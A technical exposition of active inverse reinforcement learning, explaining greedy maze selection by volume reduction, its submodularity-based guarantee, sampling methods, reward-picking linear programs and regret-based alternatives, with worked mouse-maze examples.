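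Better experiments may also use more of the budget. The usual remedy is to divide each experiment's guaranteed gain by the amount of budget it uses, then compare the results. If the corridor took twice as long to build as the two arms, it would score 0.41 against their 0.5, and the learner would start with the arms. *Adaptive Maximization of Pointwise Submodular Functions With Budget Constraint* (2016) also covers cases where a set of experiments doesn't use the sum of what each would use alone, for example because one maze can be quickly converted into another.

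### Diminishing returns

Looking only one step ahead can be a very bad way to plan. It works here because the volume objective is *submodular*, which means that a given observation removes less the more the learner already knows. Let $\mathcal{E}'$ be part of a longer series of experiments $\mathcal{E}$, and let $(E,\pi)$ be a new experiment with its result. Then

$$f(\mathcal{E}'\cup\{(E,\pi)\}) - f(\mathcal{E}') \;\ge\; f(\mathcal{E}\cup\{(E,\pi)\}) - f(\mathcal{E}).$$

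The left side is the volume of the rewards that fit $\mathcal{E}'$ but not the new result, and the right side is the same volume for $\mathcal{E}$. Any reward that fits the longer series also fits the shorter one, so the rewards counted on the right are a subset of those counted on the left. This proof doesn't depend on the shape of the consistent sets, so it also holds when the learner sees only paths and the sets aren't convex.

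For example, seeing a mouse go to x at $k = 1$ removes 0.6 as a first observation, only 0.1 after the mouse has gone to x at $k = 0$, and nothing after the mouse has gone to x at $k = 2$.

Diminishing returns also save computation. The amount that an environment is *sure* to remove can't rise from one round to the next, so the learner can treat last round's figures as upper limits. In round 2 of the run above, it recomputes the figures in order, starting with the highest. It finds that $k = 1$, $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ now remove at least 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. The next old figure, for $k = 4$, was 0.205. Since this can't have risen, $k = 3$ must be the best choice and the learner can skip the other seven mazes. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, used this method for a closely related rule that decides which sensors to read. It cut the number of evaluations by a factor of about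 3.5 to 7 with 46 temperature sensors, and by 30 to 38 with 357 traffic sensors.

### The guarantee

To say how good the greedy rule is, Amin and Singh compare it with the best possible strategy. A strategy $\mathcal{A}$ that runs at most $n$ experiments may use all earlier results when it picks the next environment. For each reward $R$, let $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{A},R)$ be all the series of experiments that could arise when $\mathcal{A}$ meets an agent with that reward. There may be several, since an indifferent agent can act in more than one way. The benchmark is

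$$\mathrm{OPT}_n = \max_{\mathcal{A}}\;\min_{R}\;\min_{\mathcal{E}\,\in\,\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{A},R)} f(\mathcal{E}).$$

So $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ is the largest volume that any strategy can be *certain* of removing with $n$ experiments, even if it meets the least convenient agent and that agent breaks every tie in the least convenient way. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule removes at least $\mathrm{OPT}_n - \varepsilon$ if its budget is

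$$B = n\ln\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof has three steps. The first imagines an answer key $T$, which lists one result for every environment in the universe. Someone who can read the key looks for the smallest set of environments whose listed results together remove a volume of $\alpha$. The size of that set under the most awkward key is the *identification cost* of $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{GIC}_\alpha = \max_{T}\;\min_{S\,\subseteq\,\mathcal{U}:\;f(T(S))\,\ge\,\alpha}|S|,$$

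where $T(S)$ is the set of environments in $S$ paired with their listed results. The key need not describe any possible agent. It may claim that a mouse prefers x at $k = 3$ but y at $k = 2$, which contradicts itself.

Removing $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ never takes more than $n$ environments. We can show this by running the best strategy and taking its results from the key. If the results fit some reward, the strategy removes at least $\mathrm{OPT}_n$, because it is guaranteed to do so for any agent. If the results contradict one another, no reward fits them, so those $n$ or fewer environments remove the entire volume.

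The next step is to show that the greedy rule always has a good move, because some environment is sure to close at least $1/n$ of the remaining gap to the benchmark. Suppose the learner has removed $f(\mathcal{E})$ so far, leaving a gap of $g = \mathrm{OPT}_n - f(\mathcal{E}) > 0$. If no environment were sure to close $1/n$ of this gap, every environment would have a possible result that removes less than $g/n$. Put these results into a key. By the first step, at most $n$ of the environments bring the total up to $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ under this key, so together they close the gap. But by diminishing returns, together they remove at most the sum of what each would remove now, which is less than $n \times g/n = g$, a contradiction.

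Finally, the greedy rule picks the environment with the largest sure gain, so each experiment multiplies the gap by at most $1 - 1/n$. The gap is at most $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ at the start. After $B$ experiments,

$$\mathrm{OPT}_n - f(\mathcal{E}) \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}_n\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)^{B} \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}_n\,e^{-B/n},$$

and this is $\varepsilon$ when $B = n\ln(\mathrm{OPT}_n/\varepsilon)$.

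The last inequality applies to any budget. With $B = n$, the greedy rule removes at least $1 - 1/e$ of $\mathrm{OPT}_n$, or 63 percent. With twice as many experiments as the best strategy, it removes at least 86 percent, and with three times as many, 95 percent. A greedy learner with 25 experiments is certain to remove at least 99 percent of what the best strategy could guarantee with five.

### How much the guarantee is worth

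The guarantee is weak in the run above because its benchmark is low. A mouse that prefers y to x goes to y in every maze, so observing it removes only half of the square, even if the learner runs all eleven mazes. $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ is therefore 0.5 for every $n$. The greedy rule reaches 0.5 with its first experiment, so the theorem doesn't account for the further 0.446 removed in rounds 2 to 5.

The benchmark becomes more useful if the laboratory can also lengthen the arm that leads to y, so that $k$ runs from −10 to 10. $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ is then 0.5, 0.744, 0.856 and 0.9 for one, two, three and four experiments. More experiments do not raise it above 0.9, because for a ratio between 0.8 and 1 none of the 21 mazes can remove the remaining 0.1. The greedy rule reaches each of these four values with the same number of experiments. The theorem is far more conservative, requiring a budget of 18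 experiments for $n = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The greedy rule is not always optimal. Suppose that only the mazes with $k = -2$, 0, 1 and 5 are available and the learner has two experiments. The greedy learner begins with $k = 0$, which splits the square in half. If the mouse goes to x, the best follow-up is $k = 5$, and if the mouse then goes to y, an area of 0.336 is left. A learner that planned both experiments together would start with $k = 1$, which splits the square slightly unevenly. The remaining mazes divide these two parts more evenly than they divide the halves, and never leave an area of more than 0.32.

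The theorem also doesn't compare the greedy rule with the best choice for the particular agent being observed. For the mouse with a ratio of 0.1, one well-chosen maze was as good as five chosen greedily, and the difference can be much larger for other agents and universes. No rule could do as well as hindsight for every agent. But a learner with good reason to think that most mice care little for y should use that information, which it can build into $\mu$.

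The logarithm in the budget can also be large. Suppose the learner wants to narrow the reward in a maze of 100 squares to a hundredth of its range in each of the 98 directions that experiments can constrain. The remaining volume would be around $10^{-196}$ of the box. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to matter on that scale makes the logarithm about 450, and a guarantee that needs 450 times the best strategy's budget has no practical use. The theorem is informative about the early experiments, which remove most of the volume, but not very informative about the fine adjustments at the end.

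### Where the theorem comes from

Amin and Singh treat the hidden reward as a function that labels each environment with a policy. This makes their problem a case of *active learning*, where a learner requests labels and tries to identify the hypothesis that produces them using as few labels as possible. The hypotheses that fit the labels so far form the *version space*, which here is the consistent set. The two-arm maze is an especially close match because each trial shows which side of a line the pair of rewards lies on. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) studies questions of this form and also measures progress by the prior probability removed from the version space.

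Most of the proof is adapted from Guillory and Bilmes's *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010), which built on work by Hanneke (2006). Their problem is to reach a target at the lowest cost, given a finite list $H$ of hypotheses. For a whole-number target $\alpha$, the worst-case cost of their greedy rule is at most $1 + \ln(\alpha|H|)$ times that of the best strategy. The rule can reach the target exactly because the list is finite. Once the gap is smaller than the contribution of a single hypothesis, one more question closes it. A continuous range of rewards has no smallest contribution, so Amin and Singh's theorem only guarantees reducing the gap to $\varepsilon$.

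Guillory and Bilmes also allow the target to depend on the hidden hypothesis. For example, an advertiser may want to reach all the snowboarders in a social network without knowing who they are. Identifying them exactly may be wasteful if a few well-connected people would reach them all. In a test on a network of Enron e-mails, with many almost identical candidate groups, a learner that first identified the group exactly needed 231 advertisements on average, while one that learned only what helped it to reach the group needed 179. The groups were artificial, but a learner that infers a reward in order to act on it faces the same choice, and the volume objective always favours learning more.

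According to *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016), Cuong, Lee and Ye proved the 63 percent figure for equal budgets in 2014, for the worst-case reduction of the version space under any prior. Their rule picks the example whose most probable label has the lowest probability. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) explains that this is the same as maximising the worst-case gain at each step, so the rule matches Amin and Singh's when the agent's reward determines its behaviour.

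### Planning for the average agent

Golovin and Krause plan for the average case with a greedy rule that picks the item with the largest expected gain, given a prior and the answers so far. They call an objective *adaptive submodular* if an item's expected gain never rises as answers come in, and they prove that the greedy rule then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best expected value for the same budget. If the greedy rule takes $B$ steps and the optimal policy takes $n$, the fraction is at least $1 - e^{-B/n}$, the same formula as before.

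They also prove that the probability removed from a version space has this property. If the possible answers to a question would leave probabilities $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the expected amount removed is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ne j} a_i a_j}{\sum_i a_i},$$

and this can only fall if some of the $a_i$ shrink. The proof assumes that the hypothesis determines the answer. That is reasonable for an optimal agent whose full policy the learner sees, provided that ties are rare. A single path on a slippery floor doesn't fit the assumption, because the same mouse could produce many different paths. Guillory and Bilmes allow several valid answers to the same question, so their approach suits paths better.

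With two possible outcomes, the average-case and worst-case rules both choose the most even split, so they agree in the two-arm maze. They can disagree when there are more outcomes. For example, suppose one environment has two equally likely outcomes, and another has one outcome with probability 0.55 and nine with probability 0.05 each. The first always removes 0.5 of the probability, while the second removes 0.45 in the worst case but 0.675 on average. The first is better for a learner that has only one mouse and wants to limit the worst case, and the second is better for a laboratory that will repeat the study with hundreds of mice. *Robust Adaptive Submodular Maximization* (2021) compares policies built for each aim with a hybrid of the two.

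The average-case guarantee weakens gradually if the learner chooses imperfectly, as it may in practice because it has to estimate volumes from samples. If every choice has at least half the expected gain of the best one, the guaranteed share falls from 63 to 39 percent. An error in the prior has a similar effect. If the learner's probability for every reward is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the correct one, the guaranteed share is 47 percent.

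Golovin and Krause also give the learner a way to judge when to stop. The learner adds up the largest expected gains among the remaining environments, one for each experiment it has left. No plan can gain more than this sum on average. After the first four rounds of the greedy run, only $k = 10$ has any expected gain, at 0.021. After the fifth round the sum is 0, so a learner with experiments left should use them on new kinds of maze.

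For a different goal, finding the right hypothesis with the fewest questions on average, they first claimed that the greedy rule was within a logarithmic factor of the best strategy for adaptive submodular objectives in general. Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017, and the corrected factor is the square of the logarithm. Kosaraju and colleagues and Dasgupta had already proved the logarithmic factor for the version-space problem by other means.

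### Could another rule do much better?

Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no fast algorithm can improve much on these guarantees for the general problems. Golovin and Krause cite a result by Feige about covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets, a task with no uncertainty. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this task can beat $1 - 1/e$ by any constant amount. Guillory and Bilmes prove a similar limit for their problem, so their logarithmic factor is the best possible up to a constant.

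These limits apply to the hardest problems in very broad families. In the examples from Guillory and Bilmes's proof, every question has only one possible answer, so the learner gains no information about the hidden hypothesis. Choosing mazes for a mouse looks quite different and may be easier, though nobody seems to have proved it.

Guarantees are much weaker for objectives without diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause construct treasure hunts in which groups of items together encode where the treasure is. If only finding the treasure counts, each item looks worthless until the learner has the rest of its group, so a greedy rule has no basis for choosing any of them. They prove, again under a standard assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best strategy's value here. The volume objective avoids this problem because it gives credit for every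 location that an item rules out.

### When a list fixed in advance is good enough

A greedy learner must wait for each result before setting up the next environment. Choosing all the environments beforehand would often be more convenient.

With the 21 two-arm mazes, four adaptive experiments are enough to leave an area of at most 0.1 for any mouse, but a fixed list needs eleven to guarantee the same. The fixed list is longer because it has to include the right tests for every possible mouse, and most of them will be useless for the one being tested. The gap is larger for a learner with full control over the dynamics. Its binary search uses seven successive gambles, and a fixed list would need 127 to match it.

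Guillory and Bilmes use the same idea to show that the disadvantage of a fixed list has no upper limit. If the answer is a threshold on a line with $|H|$ possible positions, binary search finds it in $\log_2|H|$ questions, while a fixed list needs about $|H|$. Golovin and Krause show that the disadvantage is of the same order when averaged over all thresholds. In the Enron network, with simpler candidate groups, an advertiser that ignored all feedback had to send 3,091 advertisements, compared with 157 for one that used it.

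Adapting beats a fixed list of experiments only if one result changes which experiment is worth running next. In Golovin and Krause's model of temperature sensors, the readings follow a joint normal distribution, so the remaining uncertainty depends on where the working sensors are but not on what they read. If no sensor fails, the learner can choose all the locations in advance without losing anything. Asadpour and colleagues proved that even if sensors fail independently, the best fixed choice achieves at least 63 percent of what the best adaptive one does with the same number of sensors.

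Adapting also matters less if each experiment tests many values of $k$ at once. Together, the corridors of eleven and twelve squares test every $k$ from −9 to 9. If the learner sees the full policy in both, the remaining area is at most 0.1 for any mouse. Four adaptive trials with two arms give the same guarantee, but the laboratory can build both corridors before the mouse arrives.

In Amin and Singh's simulations, the greedy rule did better than two rules that ignored earlier results. But both rules chose mazes at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from adapting and how much a carefully chosen fixed list of mazes would have achieved.

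## How is the greedy rule computed, and how did it do in tests?

In the two-arm maze, applying the greedy rule took a few subtractions. In a 10 by 10 maze, the learner would have to go through $2^{180}$ mazes, find every policy that the agent might show in each, and compute the volume that each policy would remove from a polytope in 100 dimensions. Even one such volume is out of reach by direct counting, because cutting each side of the box into ten parts gives $10^{100}$ cells. Amin and Singh concede that nobody can compute the rule exactly without further assumptions about the environments or the rewards. They use random samples instead. Spelled out, one round goes like this:

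1. Draw ten mazes at random.
2. Draw 1,000 rewards at random from the consistent set $K$.
3. Work out the optimal policy for every reward in every maze.
4. For each policy, count the rewards under which it would not be optimal. Their share of the 1,000 estimates how much of the remaining volume that policy would remove.
5. Score each maze by its lowest share, and run the maze with the highest score.

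If there are no ties, each reward has one optimal policy and fits only that policy. For each maze, the learner can therefore group the 1,000 rewards by optimal policy, and the maze's score is the share of rewards outside the largest group. This requires solving 10,000 small planning problems per round, which a computer can do quickly.

### Drawing rewards from a polytope

Amin and Singh draw rewards from $K$ by *hit-and-run sampling*. The sampler starts at a reward inside $K$, picks a random direction, finds where the line through that reward in that direction enters and leaves $K$, and jumps to a random point between the two. It then repeats this from the new point, always staying inside $K$. Drawing from the whole box and discarding the rewards outside $K$ would be simpler, but after a few experiments $K$ may fill so little of the box that no draw lands in it.

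After the experiments with $k = 2$ and $k = 5$ in the two-arm maze, the remaining wedge is the region where $y/x$ lies between 0.3277 and 0.64. If the walk is at $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.25$ and the random direction is horizontal, the line is inside the wedge from $x = 0.39$ to $x = 0.76$. The next point keeps $y = 0.25$, and its $x$ is drawn uniformly from that range. For a polytope, each inequality limits how far the walk can go along the line, and the tightest limit in each direction sets that end of the range. With 10,000 inequalities in 100 unknowns, a step takes about a million multiplications.

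In the long run, the walk visits all parts of $K$ equally often. How long that takes depends on the shape of $K$ and the number of dimensions. According to *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (2022), hit-and-run spreads out quickly from any interior point, whereas a walk limited to small steps can get stuck in a corner. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (2026) proves that if the body is about equally wide in all directions and the walk has a good start, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the dimension. A consistent set is more likely to be long and thin, so the learner should rescale it first.

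These theorems don't establish how many steps are enough in practice. An older bound, quoted in *Quantum algorithm for estimating volumes of convex bodies* (2019), leads to more than $10^{18}$ steps for 100 squares. Users of the method take far fewer and check whether the results look stable. Amin and Singh don't report how many steps they took.

### Are 1,000 rewards enough?

Counting works well in the wedge. A trial at $k = 3$ would split it 41 to 59, and one at $k = 4$ would split it 74 to 26. With 1,000 points, the standard error of these percentages is about 1.5 points, so the learner would almost certainly see that $k = 3$ is better. The standard error depends on the share and the number of points but not on the number of dimensions, so with 1,000 evenly spread points the learner can tell a half from a third as well in 100 dimensions as in two.

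A 100-square maze allows so many policies that two sampled rewards may rarely share an optimal one. Amin and Singh don't discuss this problem, but a rough calculation shows how serious it could be. Suppose that two random rewards agree on the best action in any given square half the time, and that only 30 of the 100 squares count as independent. The two rewards then have the same optimal policy with probability $2^{-30}$. A sample of 1,000 rewards contains about 500,000 pairs, so the chance of even one match is about 1 in 2,000. Without a match, every group consists of a single reward and every maze scores 0.999, so the learner in effect picks one of its ten mazes at random.

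This probably describes the early rounds. Later, the remaining rewards agree on more squares, larger groups form, and the scores begin to differ. The greedy rule beat random choice in the test described below, which suggests the scores were informative at some point.

Exact ties cause another problem. Suppose two neighbouring squares in a 10 by 10 maze are both worth 0 and are walled off together from the rest. If the agent stays put in whichever of the two it starts in, each square must be worth at least as much as the other, so their rewards are equal. $K$ is then flat in one direction and has a volume of 0. Judged by volume, the learner is finished, although it may know almost nothing about the other 98 squares. If each wall is present with probability one half, a maze of this size has between two and three closed-off pairs on average. The learner can avoid the problem by sampling and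 measuring within the flat set, but it must first detect that the set is flat. Amin and Singh don't say how their simulated agent broke ties or how they dealt with flat sets.

The theorem about the greedy rule also applies less directly when the learner draws only ten mazes, because it assumes that the learner finds the best maze in the whole universe. Ten random mazes have a 65 percent chance of including one of the best 10 percent, and a 10 percent chance of including one of the best 1 percent. That is good enough if useful mazes are common, but if only a few can settle a question, the learner will usually miss them.

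### Sampling when the learner sees only a path

With trajectory observation, the consistent set may be a union of an enormous number of polytopes. To simplify this, Amin and Singh simulate a path, fill in the agent's actions in all other squares arbitrarily, and use only the polytope for the completed policy.

This may be good enough for a rough forecast of what a maze might reveal, but it would be dangerous to use as a record of what the learner has seen. In the earlier example, the mouse went through the left of two doors and could then go on to x or y. If it values x at 0.8 and y at 0, and the learner fills in "went on to y", the resulting polytope contains only rewards with y at 0.5 or more, which excludes the true reward.

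In a dry maze, it is better to sample the exact consistent set directly with hit-and-run. This works if the learner watches until the mouse settles down, because the set is then convex. To find where a line leaves the set, the learner tries points along it and checks whether the observed path is optimal for each. When the set is a union of several convex bodies, *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (2026) uses hit-and-run to draw points from the separate bodies. That could help when the learner is unsure about one or two junctions, but not when it would have to go through $10^{61}$ completions.

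### Picking a single reward

Sampling tells the learner where to look next. To report an answer, it also has to pick one reward from $K$. Amin and Singh extend a rule by Ng and Russell, which prefers rewards that make the agent's choices look clearly right and that are 0 in most states:

$$\max_{R\,\in\,K(\mathcal{E})}\;\sum_{s}\Bigl(\min_{i,\;a\neq\pi^i(s)}\bigl[(P^i_{\pi}-P^i_a)(I-\gamma P^i_{\pi})^{-1}R\bigr](s)\;-\;\lambda\,|R(s)|\Bigr).$$

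The square bracket, which comes from the Ng–Russell condition, is what the agent would lose by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ of experiment $i$. The *margin* of a state is the smallest such loss over all experiments and all actions the agent did not take. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for rewards that differ from 0. Adding two unknowns per state, one for the margin and one for the absolute value, turns this into a linear program, with 300 unknowns for 100 squares. Amin and Singh also considered summing a separate margin for every state of every experiment, but that program would grow too fast. They call both versions heuristics.

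The four-square corridor shows how much the answer can depend on $\lambda$. Suppose the learner has seen the mouse walk right and stay in square 4, and knows only that all rewards lie between −10 and 10. The margins add up to

$$2.44\,R(4) - 0.64\,R(3) - 0.8\,R(2) - R(1).$$

(Square 4 itself contributes nothing, because pushing against the end wall has the same effect as staying.) The linear program then gives these answers:

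| Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | Rewards chosen for squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| below 0.64 | −10, −10, −10, 10 |
| 0.64 to 0.8 | −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −10, 0, 0, 10 |
| 1 to 2.44 | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| above 2.44 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The observed behaviour is the same in every row. The last row appears because doubling all rewards doubles both the margins and the penalty. If the margins of some reward outweigh its penalty, the program scales that reward up to the limit of the box. Otherwise, it scales all rewards down to 0. In their mazes, Amin and Singh found that rewards began to fall to 0 at a $\lambda$ of about 1. They used a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and report that much smaller values gave similar results.

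### The 2016 test

The tests placed a simulated agent in a 10 by 10 grid in which one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The learner could build walls, and it had to work out where the rewards were and their relative sizes. The error was the largest difference between the true and the estimated reward in any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

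Amin and Singh compared the greedy rule with two that chose mazes at random. One built each wall with probability one half. The other gave each row and column its own random density of walls, which produced more varied mazes. The greedy rule drew its ten candidates from this second distribution. All three used the same linear program with the same $\lambda$, so they differed only in how they chose mazes.

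| Method | Mazes observed | Error (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of the two random rules | 25 | 0.969 ± 0.243 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.968 ± 0.070 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.269 ± 0.030 |

These are the results for policy observation. For trajectories, the paper shows a graph but gives no figures.

A learner that never watched the agent and guessed 5 for every square would have an error of 5. The best single maze did no better, even though Amin and Singh picked it afterwards from 100 mazes, each tried with ten values of $\lambda$. A learner that found the large reward and put 0 everywhere else would have an error of 1, about the same as the random rule. The greedy learner's error of 0.269 means that it had typically found the small rewards too and had their size roughly right.

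After 25 rounds, the greedy and random rules differ by nearly three standard errors, which is reasonably convincing for 20 simulations. Amin and Singh suggest that the random rules stagnated because they had already got all the information that typical mazes can provide. The greedy learner drew from the same kind of mazes, but it examined 250 of them on the computer to choose the 25 it showed the agent.

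The size of the errors is less informative than the ranking, because the test suited the linear program. The program is biased towards rewards of 0, and 94 of the 100 squares were worth 0. It also scales its answer up to the limit of the box, and the largest true reward was at that limit. If the agent's rewards had been 6 and 0.6 instead of 10 and 1, its behaviour and the program's answer would have been the same, but the error would have been about 4. No series of mazes could have prevented this, because no experiment can reveal the units of reward. Measuring the error on canonical forms would have avoided the problem.

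The agent was also ideal for the test because it always acted optimally, knew each maze from the start and revealed its action in every square. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that, with such an agent and sparse rewards, choosing mazes by their estimated worst-case gain saves about a third of the observations. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Villin and colleagues later tested other selection rules, also in simulation.

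### Acting on the average of the remaining rewards

If $K$ is still large when the budget runs out, one more principled choice than the linear program is to minimize the average loss over all remaining rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the learner can do this by planning with only the average of these rewards, their *centroid*. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward.

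A learner that has already drawn 1,000 rewards by hit-and-run can average them. In the wedge, the centroid is $x = 0.667$, $y = 0.323$, which gives a ratio of 0.484, compared with the mouse's true ratio of 0.5.

The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli object to weighting the whole box evenly, because this makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen anything. In the two-arm maze with $k = 3$, 74 percent of the unit square belongs to mice that go to y. This may not be a flaw, since y is three steps closer. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that make every policy equally probable in the observed environment. With these weights, if rewards may depend on the action and the agent is optimal, the centroid in each state the agent visited is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for every other action, and in unvisited states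 it is the same for all actions.

This reward again encodes the copied policy. In their simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions in a grid, and the resulting policy still tended to repeat the agent's old actions. So a learner that has seen one environment, with no preference among policies, has little advantage over one that copies the agent's policy. The result doesn't extend easily to several environments, because weights that are neutral in one may not be neutral in another.

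### Guarding against the worst case

When a single bad outcome would be serious, the learner may prefer to limit the largest possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) develops this approach. In its example, the learner uses six demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how strongly a person called Alice prefers one way of driving along a road to another. The rewards that fit this data give values from −0.62 to 1.02 for the strength of her preference, and the true value is 0.39. The midpoint of that range, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

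When the loss is an ordinary distance, this method can at most halve the worst error. It can do better when the learner has to choose a policy. The all-zero reward is always in $K$, and a machine that planned with it might pick a terrible policy. But planning with a reward that makes the observed policy the only optimal one would give zero loss in the environment where the learner watched the agent.

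The safest reward may even lie outside $K$. Suppose a machine must choose one of three doors for a mouse. The left door is worth 1 and the right door 0, or the reverse, or any mixture of the two, and the middle door is always worth 0.5. Either outer door could lose 1, while the middle door loses at most 0.5. Yet no reward in $K$ makes the middle door the only best choice, so planning with a reward from $K$ gives no reason to prefer it.

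This caution can be excessive if the worst case is very unlikely. The safest policy is also hard to compute in general, but estimating the difference between two given policies, as in Alice's case, is much easier because the learner only needs the lowest and highest values over a convex set.

The learner can also use the worst-case loss to decide whether it needs more data. If an error of 0.82 is too large, it can choose its next experiment as Lazzati and Metelli propose, by picking the one guaranteed to reduce this loss the most. This is the greedy rule applied to the loss from a particular decision instead of the volume.

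## Is volume the right quantity to reduce?

A consistent set with a small volume can still leave the learner with large errors. Suppose each square in a 100-square maze has a reward between 0 and 1, and the experiments have ruled out 99 percent of the volume of possible rewards. If the remaining 1 percent is a cube, its sides are $0.01^{1/100} = 0.955$ long, so the learner knows hardly more about the reward of any one square than it did at the start.

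A thin set is worse than a cube of the same volume, because it can leave one reward completely unknown. Suppose the learner knows 99 rewards to within an interval of width 0.01 and knows nothing about the last one, whose range has width 1. The volume is then $10^{-198}$. A cube of that volume has sides of about 0.0105, so the learner would know every reward almost exactly. Both outcomes are equally good under the volume rule. Narrowing a reward's interval from width 1 to 0.5 also counts the same as narrowing it from 0.01 to 0.005, because both halve the volume.

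A large volume, on the other hand, can be harmless. Suppose a lava square is worth between −100 and 0, and the agent avoids it in every possible maze if it is worth less than −50. A learner that has only narrowed the value to below −50 still has half the range left, but it will plan correctly with any value in that half.

Even when a difference changes behaviour, volume ignores how much reward a mistake would lose. In the two-arm maze with y one step away and x three steps further, a mouse with $x = 1$ goes to x if $y$ is below 0.512. Sending it to y by mistake loses only 0.01 in reward if $y = 0.51$, but 2.06 if $y = 0.1$.

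Amin and Singh still had good reasons to use volume. Their learner needs no formula for the agent's mistakes, because it assumes the agent makes none, and their theorem guarantees that the greedy rule with a larger budget comes close to the best strategy. That theorem relies on diminishing returns, which reductions in loss don't always have. Suppose a machine must choose between a route worth 1.6 and a route through two squares, each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it learns that one square is worth 1, the second route is worth 1.5 on average, so it still takes the first. If it learns that both are worth 1, it switches and gains 0.4. A learner that chose each experiment by the immediate reduction in loss would therefore assign no value to examining either square.

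### Choosing the maze where the best guess does worst

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem while still using loss. Their learner looks for the environment where it would currently do worst, whether or not a single observation would correct its performance there.

The learner starts with a prior over reward functions. It assumes that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that in environment $E$ it chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

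$$\pi_{R,E}(a|s) = \frac{\exp\bigl(c\,Q_{R,E}(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_b \exp\bigl(c\,Q_{R,E}(s,b)\bigr)}.$$

Here $Q_{R,E}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, and $c$ sets how reliably it picks better actions. (The entropy-regularised agent differs slightly, because it takes the randomness of its later choices into account.) After observing trajectories $\tau_i$ in environments $E_i$, the learner's *posterior*, its updated belief about the reward, is

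$$\Pr(R\,|\,\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \Pr(R)\,\prod_i\;\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{R,E_i}(a|s).$$

For example, suppose the learner sees a mouse go to y in a two-arm maze where y is one step away and x is four steps further. With $x = 1$ and $c = 2$, the mouse goes to y with probability 0.71 if $y = 0.5$ and 0.25 if $y = 0.3$. The observation therefore multiplies the odds of $y = 0.5$ over $y = 0.3$ by about 2.8. The volume rule would have permanently excluded $y = 0.3$.

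To choose the next environment, the learner computes

$$E_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{E\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_{R,E} - V^{\pi}_{R,E}\bigr].$$

The bracket is the *regret* of policy $\pi$, the value it loses compared with an optimal policy for the reward $R$. The expectation averages this regret over the learner's beliefs, and the minimum picks the policy that loses least on average. That policy is optimal for the average reward $\bar R$, as with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid. The score of an environment is therefore $\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_{R,E}] - V^*_{\bar R,E}$, which is how much more value the learner could expect to obtain there if it knew the true reward.

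In the two-arm maze, the regret and volume rules often pick the same mazes. Suppose the mouse always chooses optimally and keeps going to x, y is one step away in every maze, and all rewards in the unit square are equally likely at the start. The regret rule then picks $k = 0$, 3, 6 and 9, just as the volume rule did. But making both arms three steps longer cuts the regret by almost half and doesn't change how much the mouse's choice reveals.

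Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the largest regret in the universe is zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment the learner could have chosen. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means the policy loses nothing under any reward the learner considers possible. If the true reward is among these, the policy is optimal for it.

However, if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, no finite number of observations can reduce the regret to zero unless it was zero before the first experiment. Every action has some probability under every reward, so the observations never rule out a reward completely. A small regret is still informative. If the learner's beliefs are sound and the largest regret is 0.1, the chance of losing more than 1 in any given environment is at most 10 percent.

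The state with the highest regret also isn't always the most useful one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, where the learner may ask what the agent would do in one of them. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible regret is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so a learner that asks about the state with the highest regret chooses the first. This reduces the average regret over both starting states from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second state would have reduced it to 1. A learner that watches a whole trajectory from the first state avoids this mistake,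 because it sees the agent choose in both.

### Searching for the maze

The learner can't compute the regret of each environment if there are too many. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a shortcut for universes where the learner can set each state's transition probabilities separately. One of their tests had 50 states with 15 options each, which makes about $6 \times 10^{58}$ environments.

The shortcut, *extended value iteration*, keeps a running estimate of the optimal values for each sampled reward and for the average reward. In each state $s$, it chooses the option that maximises

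$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\max_a\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\,V_R(s')\Bigr] - \max_b\sum_{s'}P_b(s,s')\,V_{\bar R}(s').$$

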